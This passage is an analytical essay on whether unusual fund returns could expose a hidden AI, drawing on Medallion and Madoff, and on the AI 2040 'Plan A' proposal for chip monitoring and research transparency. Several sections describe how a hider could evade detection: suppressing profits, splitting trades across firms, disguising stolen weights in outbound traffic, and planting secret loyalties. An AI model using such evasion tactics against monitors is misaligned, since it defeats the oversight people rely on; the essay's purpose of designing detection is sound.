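Luck could even produce 31 years without a loss. A manager who avoids a loss in three years out of four has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of doing so 31 times running, so one manager in a group of 10,000 might well manage it. The size of Medallion's profits rules out luck. According to Guo and Liu's figures, the fund earned more than 31 percent before fees in every year from 1990 to 2018. Even if an ordinary manager had a 50 percent chance of doing that in any one year, which is far too generous, the chance that any of 10,000 managers would do it 29 years in a row would be only about 1 in 54,000.

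Some people who rule out luck suggest AI instead. In *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, Calvello (2020) replied that Cornell was baffled only because he assumed investing was a human activity. Calvello set fraud aside and hinted that the source of the returns might be "not truly human", pointing to a new wave of AI systems that learn without human data. He offered no evidence that Renaissance had such a system. Medallion also earned 77 percent in 1990 and 93 percent in 1994, before such systems were invented, and whatever produced those profits may well explain the later ones too. Renaissance does trade by algorithm, but so do many firms with no advanced AI to hide.

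Medallion's secrecy isn't a sign of hidden AI either, because any fund with a good method has reason to keep it quiet. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 signals that researchers had found to predict share returns. Investments based on the signals earned 58 percent less after publication. Up to 26 percentage points of that drop may have come from signals that had worked partly by chance, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 to investors who read the research and traded on it.

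### Madoff's returns and the man who doubted them

Madoff was well known on Wall Street for a large share-dealing business, and he also managed billions of dollars for investors. In December 2008 he confessed that the investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

Harry Markopolos, who worked for an investment firm in Boston, had suspected fraud since about 1999, when colleagues asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. He explains in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009) that Madoff reported losses in only 3 of the 87 months from 1993 to March 2000, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell in 28. Madoff claimed to buy shares and limit his losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, so his returns should have partly followed the market. Markopolos expected a correlation of about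 50 percent but found 6 percent. He also found that too few of the right options existed for Madoff to be doing what he claimed.

Madoff's returns were suspicious because they were so steady. They were in double digits each year until 2000 and in single digits afterwards, far below Medallion's, so a watcher who ranked funds by returns would have investigated Medallion first.

The returns convinced Markopolos that something was wrong, but he couldn't tell from them what it was. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) reports that in 2001 he still listed the possibility that Madoff was "incredibly talented and/or lucky". His two theories of fraud were a Ponzi scheme and front-running, in which Madoff would illegally trade ahead of his customers' orders and make real profits. Markopolos estimated that front-running could earn 30 to 60 percent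 a year, more than enough to explain the returns.

Madoff's eagerness for new money helped to show that he was running a Ponzi scheme rather than front-running. In 2002 Markopolos met 14 French and Swiss banks and funds, and all of them boasted that Madoff would still take their money even though he had closed his fund. A Ponzi scheme collapses without new money, whereas a front-runner would not want more, because larger trades earn less and are more likely to attract attention. By the same test, Medallion looks nothing like a Ponzi scheme, because it turned outsiders away and paid out its profits.

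Markopolos took his evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, at least five times:

| Date | What he sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An eight-page report, through the Boston office | The New York office never contacted him |
| 2001 | The same report with five more pages | The New York office never contacted him |
| October and November 2005 | A longer report with about 30 warning signs | An investigation that mostly pursued other questions |
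| June 2007 | Documents from a fund offering to lend investors money to put into Madoff's | He says the SEC ignored them |
| April 2008 | An updated report, sent to the SEC's new head of risk assessment | He never heard back |

Markopolos dates the second report to October 2001, while the SEC's inspector general dates it to March. The 2008 message, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, which Markopolos forwarded to the inspector general in 2009, describes another investor who had asked Madoff for records of his trades and compared them with the public record of option prices and times. None of the trades matched, and the investor withdrew the money.

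### Why the SEC missed the fraud

The inspector general later found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, counting all versions of Markopolos's complaint as one. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) reports that the SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's fund business but never confirmed his trades with an independent party. In 1992 examiners wanted records from the depository that holds American shares, but they got them from Madoff instead.

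In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time, and one team learned about the other only from Madoff. Both teams concentrated on front-running. One team drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review. The other team asked a financial institution about trades Madoff had supposedly made, and did not follow up when the institution replied that there had been no activity in the account. Investigators who took up Markopolos's 2005 report learned that Madoff held no options on a date they had asked about, and they did not follow up either.

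The narrow focus on front-running made the error worse. If Madoff's returns were too good to be honest, each failure to find front-running should have made the examiners more suspicious of a Ponzi scheme, but it seems to have reassured them.

They also started with very low prior odds of fraud. The Washington Times (2009) quotes Kotz telling senators that "a lot of people just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme". In a November 2005 e-mail exchange, Lamore (2005), in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, told SEC colleagues that Markopolos was on a "fishing expedition" and wanted to make money by exposing a fraud. Markopolos had asked about a reward. But in the same exchange he noted that it covered only cases such as front-running, which he now thought had only a slight chance of being true. His main accusation would have earned him no reward, so his interest in one was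 a poor reason to dismiss it.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* makes this point, but its writer still couldn't imagine reading the 2005 report without becoming suspicious. A fair judgment of the SEC also depends on how many equally detailed complaints about other managers turned out to be wrong. Even if most were wrong, checking a sample of trades would have been worth the effort. In the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside experts repeated parts of the examinations with independent trading data and concluded that the SEC would probably have discovered the fictitious trades that way.

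### The possible causes of unusual returns

A watcher who sees unusual returns has at least six possible causes to consider, and hidden AI should come last because the others are so much more common. An investigator could try to tell them apart like this:

| Cause | What an investigator could look for |
|---|---|
| Skill | Real trades with a small, lasting advantage across many of them |
| Luck | Results that fall back to normal, and many similar managers who failed |
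| Leverage | Large loans, and correspondingly large losses when the investments fall |
| Inside information | Trades shortly before company announcements, and contact with people who knew |
| Fraud | Trades that don't appear in anyone else's records |
| Hidden AI | Real profits together with chips, power or staff that the declared business doesn't need |

These causes can also combine, as skill and leverage apparently do at Medallion. A hidden AI would probably produce the same small, lasting advantage as a skilled firm, so trading records alone might never be enough to tell the two apart.

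### How suspicious should unusual returns make us?

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 1 fund in 10,000 is secretly run by a superhuman AI, and that 1 percent of ordinary funds have unusual returns for one of the other reasons. If the AI's fund has unusual returns half the time, the likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 1, or 50. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a fund with unusual returns hides an AI are:

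1/9,999 × 50 ≈ 1/200

This is a probability of about 0.5 percent. Counting funds gives the same answer. Among 10,000 funds, about 100 ordinary ones will have unusual returns, and the single AI fund has a 50 percent chance of having them too.

A careful hider would not let its profits stand out so often. It could stop trading once it had earned a normal amount, or divide its trades among several companies so that none looked exceptional. Here is how the result changes:

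| How often the hidden AI shows unusual returns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a fund with unusual returns hides an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.05% |
| 1%, the same as ordinary funds | 1 | 0.01% |

In the last row, unusual returns are not evidence either way. If the AI were even more cautious, they would be slight evidence that a fund was ordinary.

Holding back costs the hider money, so it is a form of secrecy tax, like Britain's decision to let some enemy ships pass. How much profit a hider would give up depends on why it is trading. A company that only needs to pay for its chips could readily give up most of its possible profit, while one that must raise tens of billions of dollars a year might have to risk detection.

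A more extreme record would be stronger evidence. Suppose only 1 ordinary fund in 10,000 ever does as well as Medallion, while a hidden AI does so half the time. The likelihood ratio is then 5,000, which raises the probability of a hidden AI from 1 in 10,000 to about one third. This doesn't apply to Medallion, because the odds that anyone had a superhuman AI in 1990 were far lower than 1 in 10,000. The argument would be stronger for a future fund. But a record like Medallion's is the first thing a careful hider would avoid, and the calculation fails if hidden AIs rarely produce such records.

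The result also depends on the starting odds. If a watcher already had good reason to think that 1 fund in 100 hid an AI, the likelihood ratio of 50 would give a probability of 34 percent.

### When returns could still help

Unusual returns are poor proof of a hidden AI, but they could be a good way to decide where to look. In the first version of the example, a watcher who investigated the 100 or so funds with unusual returns would have a 50 percent chance of finding the AI, compared with 1 percent for 100 funds picked at random. If the AI held back and showed unusual returns 5 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 5 percent. If it imitated ordinary funds perfectly, the search would do no better than picking funds at random.

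The Madoff case suggests that a watcher investigating unusual returns should start by getting records from third parties, such as chip sellers and electricity companies, and comparing them with what the suspect has declared. The watcher should also consider causes other than hidden AI, so that it doesn't rule out AI and miss a fraud.

Unusual returns are more informative when combined with a second clue. Suppose an investigator finds that a fund with such returns has secretly bought thousands of AI chips. If a fund hiding an AI is 100 times more likely to do this than one that isn't, and the two clues are independent, the probability that the fund is hiding an AI rises from 0.5 percent to about 33 percent. That would justify a much more expensive inquiry than the returns alone.

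But the clues may not be independent. The consultant quoted by Whyte noted that firms like Medallion gain an advantage by spending more on computers, data and quantitative researchers. A successful trading firm therefore has both unusual returns and a good reason to buy chips, and it may keep the purchases quiet to avoid helping its rivals. If chip purchases are only five times more likely at a profitable fund with a hidden AI than at one without, the probability rises to 2.4 percent. A large electricity supply would add little further evidence, since anyone who buys the chips needs power to run them. Hiring might be more revealing, because a fund that hired dozens of specialists in training very large models, but published and sold nothing, would be harder to explain as an ordinary trading business.

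Another possible sign is that many rivals' strategies stop working at about the same time. A hider can split its profits among so many companies that none of them looks unusual, but in Kyle's model those profits still come at other traders' expense. If dozens of unrelated strategies failed within a few months, a powerful new trader would be one explanation, but there are more ordinary ones. Funds that hold the same shares can all lose money when one of them has to sell, and publishing a method can quickly wipe out the profits of everyone already using it. A watcher would need to know what the strategies had in common before treating their failure as more than a coincidence. Nobody has yet shown that this sign could identify a hidden AI.

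### The cost of accusing the wrong fund

In the example where the hidden AI shows unusual returns half the time, about 200 innocent funds have unusual returns for every guilty one that does. If the AI holds back, the number is about 2,000. Publicly accusing them all would do a great deal of harm. Investors could withdraw their money, and a fund forced to publish its methods to clear its name could make those methods much less valuable. A real hider would also learn from the accusations which patterns to avoid.

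Mistaken suspicions are more dangerous between governments. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over suspected weapons that it turned out not to have. Trading profits are much weaker evidence than the reports that misled intelligence agencies about those weapons.

But fear of harming innocent people can also prevent an investigation from finding anything. The SEC Office of Inspector General reports that one team of examiners thought they might face legal action if they contacted funds that had invested with Madoff, which held statements that could have helped expose him. Regulators could reduce this problem by giving examiners clear legal authority to make confidential enquiries.

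A careless investigation can be worse than none. Kotz found that Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them the SEC had already examined him. A company with a secret AI could likewise cite a brief inspection of its trading records to reassure people. Inspectors who find nothing should therefore state exactly what they checked and avoid clearing the company altogether.

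## The AI 2040 proposal to find most chips and make research public

Monitoring can't be guaranteed to find every covert project, but it might keep the undiscovered ones small and slow. The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan, also called Plan A, relies on this idea. It acknowledges that the United States or China might hide some chips, but argues that an agreement between them could survive this for at least a decade. It also proposes publishing nearly all advanced AI research, even though this would help anyone who had hidden chips.

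### The agreement between the United States and China

In AI Futures Project's scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the deal would work. Because neither government trusts the other, each must be able to check for itself that the other is complying. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and then move the chips to data centres that both countries' inspectors could audit. AI Futures Project thinks China might accept because it shares some of America's fears about AI and, since it is behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

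Under the deal, companies would keep training models, up to a ceiling on capability that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Because much AI development would still be allowed, inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same machines. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

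### How many chips could stay hidden

AI 2040 expects the two governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Researchers working from public sources have fallen far short of the 98.5 percent figure. Koopmanschap and Barten could name the owners of 78 percent of advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI located the facilities holding only 15 percent. Two cooperating governments could do better because they could order companies to open their records, but the 98.5 percent figure is an untested estimate of what they could achieve under an agreement.

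The remaining 1.5 percent is close to AI 2040's high estimate of what a cheating country could hide. Its supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader, considers a Chinese government that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75 percent. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller hidden project of about 500,000 H100e.

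Past smuggling suggests that a state could obtain this many chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is more than the 500,000 in that branch, although ordinary companies may have bought most of them. Hiding the chips once they were running would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that even a single cluster of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, and a state with 1.5 million would need at least 15 sites of that size, or 150 sites of 10,000.

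One of the authors told the reader that the 1.5 million figure doesn't yet account for detection. This seems to conflict with the quoted passage, which already excludes diversions that leave unambiguous evidence. The author may have meant that American agencies could still find the chips later. Elsewhere the authors say that a project with about 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered. They expect to be surer by 2040, when lie detectors and better ways of checking AI work should leave them very confident that no covert project exists. Reliable lie detectors would make it much harder for officials to keep such a project secret, but nobody has built one yet.

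In *Plan A*, a post about the questions the AI 2040 proposal left open, Larsen (2026) says that many of the proposal's authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

### Why a hidden project would be slow

AI 2040 estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, even if it had 1.5 percent of the world's computing power. This is mainly because it would have so few chips. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario would go to AI research and development, so a project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of the computing power of the open projects combined.

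Larsen estimates that cutting research computing power by a factor of 10 would make the explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, the slowdown would be:

slowdown = 6ᵏ, where k = log₁₀(open research computing power / hidden computing power)

The formula gives these results for hidden projects of different sizes:

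| Hidden computing power | Compared with open research | Slowdown with Larsen's central estimate | Slowdown with his lower and upper figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 1/200 | 62 times | 18 to 120 times |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1/67 | 26 times | 10 to 44 times |
| 3 million H100e | 1/33 | 15 times | 7 to 24 times |

The last row shows a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the world's total. If an unrestricted explosion would take a year, a project of that size would take about 15 years, which fits the proposal's claim. But the claim depends on the assumption of one year. If an unrestricted explosion would take only three months, the hidden project would need less than four years. Larsen's estimate is for a single tenfold cut, and nobody knows whether it holds for much larger ones.

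Slowing a project down also gives the watcher more time to find it. A 10 percent chance of discovery each year means a 65 percent chance over ten years. The hider would probably need new chips as the old ones failed, and both governments would be watching the chip factories.

One AI 2040 author writes that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had already taken over much of the research. A covert project could then copy very capable systems before inspectors arrived, and would have much less work left to do.

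### What total research transparency would make public

AI 2040 proposes "total research transparency", which means making nearly all frontier AI research public while keeping model weights secure. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

The plan separates data centres that develop new models from those that only run approved ones. Computers at the development sites would record the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning. Anyone could ask for this information, or pay to run experiments on the newest models with the same access as a company's own researchers. Everything that left the site would go into a public database. The weights, some training data and some settings would stay locked inside, where no human could look at them directly.

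To make model weights harder to steal, AI 2040 proposes limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A thief using the whole connection would need about 12 days to steal a one-terabyte model. But everything sent out would be public, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else. If only one percent of the traffic could carry them unnoticed, the theft would take about three years, or 32 years for a ten-terabyte model. The limit therefore works only if people can spot most attempts to hide weights in ordinary-looking messages.

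Publishing the research would remove much of the reward for secret work on declared chips. Suppose a better algorithm costs $100 million to develop and earns its owner an extra $50 million for each month that rivals don't have it. A company that can keep it secret for six months earns an extra $300 million, more than the development cost. If rivals can copy it after a week, the company earns only about $12 million extra and would lose money by developing it.

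AI 2040 describes the loss of this incentive as an advantage. It warns that companies could develop AI that reasons in a form people can't read, because each company fears that a rival will do it first. If all research were public, a company would know whether a rival was trying this, and would have to share any benefit from trying it first. But advantages that come from the locked training data could last longer, so companies might compete harder over data instead.

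Public records would also make it harder to cheat at a declared site. A hider might learn to fool a few government auditors, but it couldn't predict which analyses thousands of outsiders would run. The records could help expose insiders too, since an engineer who trained a secret loyalty into a model would leave evidence of it. A loyalty planted through the locked data might still go unnoticed.

Total research transparency does not hinder a project on undeclared chips, because a state that has hidden a data centre can read the public database like everyone else and publish nothing in return. Transparency therefore penalizes a company that hides its research at a declared site, but it helps a state with its own hidden chips.

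### How much research would leak

The authors compare total research transparency with two more secretive regimes, and guess how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Regime | Who can see the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, apart from the locked material | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at guarded sites; the public gets edited reports | About 47% |
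| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send messages out | About 14% |

AI 2040 calls these guesses very rough and notes that its authors aren't security experts. It also describes a fourth option, a ban on large-scale AI research, which would leave no new algorithms to leak.

Under filtered transparency, almost half of the progress leaks because researchers go home and many good ideas are short enough to remember. Full openness would therefore leak only about 20 percentage points more. Confining the researchers to the site would stop most leaks, but people outside would have to trust the auditors inside completely.

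AI 2040 accepts the extra leakage because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Governments would have to decide which systems were safe enough to build. If the research were secret, the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies being regulated. Publishing it would let academics, rival firms and judges check the companies' arguments. They also think openness would make it harder for a company or government to abuse its control of AI. They acknowledge that openness could hinder safety research, since a company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it couldn't keep the results private.

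AI 2040's main defence against leaks is to have fewer new algorithms to leak. The two governments would hold back algorithmic progress and let AI improve mostly through additional chips, which a hidden project can't copy.

A simple example shows how much this could help. Suppose a hidden project needs 20 units of algorithmic progress and makes one unit a year by itself. It also receives whatever leaks from the open projects, so the time it needs is:

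years = 20/(1 + leaked share × open progress per year)

| Regime | If open projects make 2 units a year | If open projects make half a unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 8.5 years | 15.0 years |
| Filtered transparency | 10.3 years | 16.2 years |
| Algorithmic security | 15.6 years | 18.7 years |

With these invented numbers, slowing open progress delays a hidden project almost as much as confining every researcher would, and it makes the choice of regime less important. But if the limits fail and open research speeds up, full openness has a much larger downside.

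The example assumes that a leaked idea is as useful to a small project as to a large one. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a hidden project would gain less from leaks than the table shows. The estimate is compatible with the evidence Scher cited that many innovations took only a few chips to develop, because such innovations can still be useful mainly on a very large cluster.

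### Sharing internal models

The proposal also calls for companies to let the public use their best models, including advanced ones they now use only for internal testing, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report that draws on the Washington Post. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, said he expected the companies to dislike this.

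Published research shows how a company built its model and helps rivals build their own. Access to the model shows what it can do, which is the main thing outsiders don't know about a large AI company. AI 2040 describes using a model directly as much more informative than reading test results. A government could also require its own companies to provide this access without waiting for a treaty with China.

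Sharing a model removes the advantage of being the only one to have it. Trading is a good example. If N traders all know a share's true value in Kyle's single-round model, each one's average profit is:

√(Σ₀σᵤ²)/((N + 1)√N)

With the numbers used earlier, one trader alone would earn $100,000, while ten would earn only about $5,750 each. If ten firms could use the same model and learned the same things from it, each would earn 94 percent less than it could have alone. This works without financial disclosure rules because competition from the other traders reduces each trader's profit.

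A company could still share its second-best model and keep the best one secret. How much it gained would depend on the gap between the two models. A rule about access would therefore need some check on what the company had trained, which the development records in the AI 2040 plan could provide.

Sharing models can also help hidden projects. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of a better one, so a covert team could learn from a public model without stealing its weights. Larsen lists finding better ways to limit these gains among the team's open problems. Public access also gives criminals more chances to misuse a model, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The plan would keep records of the riskiest uses, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and still have models refuse dangerous requests.

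### Too many chips, or too few?

Relying on chips for progress creates a different danger. Larsen summarises an objection by Tom Davidson, who calls the plan's extra computing power "dry tinder". Countries would build huge numbers of chips and agree not to use most of them to speed up AI research. If the agreement collapsed, they could quickly switch those chips to that research.

AI 2040 responds to a similar concern by arguing that algorithms spread to covert projects but chips don't. If the open stock grew from 200 million H100e to 2 billion, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e would go from 1/400 the size of that stock to 1/4,000, which would make the world safer from it while the agreement lasted. But if the agreement failed, the world would be more dangerous, because the two governments would have ten times as much computing power to race with.

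Davidson's objection is serious because AI Futures Project itself expects the agreement to be fragile. Astral Codex Ten calls the agreement's collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, and notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In AI 2040, the countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably meaning that each could destroy the other's data centres. That might discourage both sides from redirecting their chips, but a mistaken accusation could lead to an attack.

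Larsen accepts that a version of the plan could limit chips instead of algorithms, and says this would be easier to enforce. One commenter thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years.

Going further than the AI 2040 plan and dismantling the chip industry would make hidden chips more valuable. One participant in the discussion pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under the plan, but might give it a large one if nobody else had any. Another replied that the hidden chips would mostly break after about five years, and guessed that spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of discovering the project. The country could make its supply last longer by keeping some chips as spares.

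### What if a small cluster were enough?

Finding 98.5 percent of the world's chips would not be enough if someone could build superintelligence with the rest. A critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to do this on modest hardware. The critic wants legal penalties for spreading new AI knowledge, which is almost the opposite of total research transparency, and points to America's long-standing secrecy about military radar and nuclear weapons. The critic argues that most AI advances so far came from researchers who published their ideas, as Google did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

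Another reader assumes that a human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the same as an H100. On that assumption, if someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million hidden H100e could run about 1.5 million human-like minds. Even 10,000 H100e, which a state might well hide, could run 10,000. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody has found such an algorithm, but AI 2040's decade of safety depends on nobody finding one soon.

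The authors replied that their plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. They thought restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but were open to a stricter version if governments wanted one and could reduce that harm. Another participant asked how the critic's alternative could remain stable. If Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories and an extremely efficient algorithm appeared, both governments would learn of it and could use it secretly. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, but valued secrecy because it might delay the discovery.

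This is probably the plan's weakest point, although secrecy would not solve the problem either. Keeping the algorithm from the public would stop a small group from using it, but not the two states best able to hide a data centre. Publishing it would at least let everyone know that it existed, but would also let them use it.

### Political feasibility

Many people doubt that governments would agree to the plan. Semafor's *View* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo answered that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped people with more political skill would build something more appealing from it. A co-author says in the online discussion that the plan probably won't happen, because it needs the American government to make a major change of course.

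AI 2040 predicts opposition from the leading AI companies, whose main advantage over competitors is often their secret algorithms, and from much of the American executive branch, which would be reluctant to show a rival its best technology. Another commenter objects that a pause with public research would waste America's lead. If the deal then collapsed, dozens of companies, rather than one or two, could build superintelligence. AI 2040 wants many companies to catch up, to reduce the risk that whoever is far ahead takes control of a country or the world. Someone who trusts the current leader more than its rivals would see this as a reason to reject the plan.

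Political support also affects how many chips would stay hidden. AI 2040 gives a range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent, assuming that the American government carries out the proposed policies competently. A government that signed reluctantly, or gave its inspectors too little money, could miss far more, and a hidden project would then need less time to catch up.
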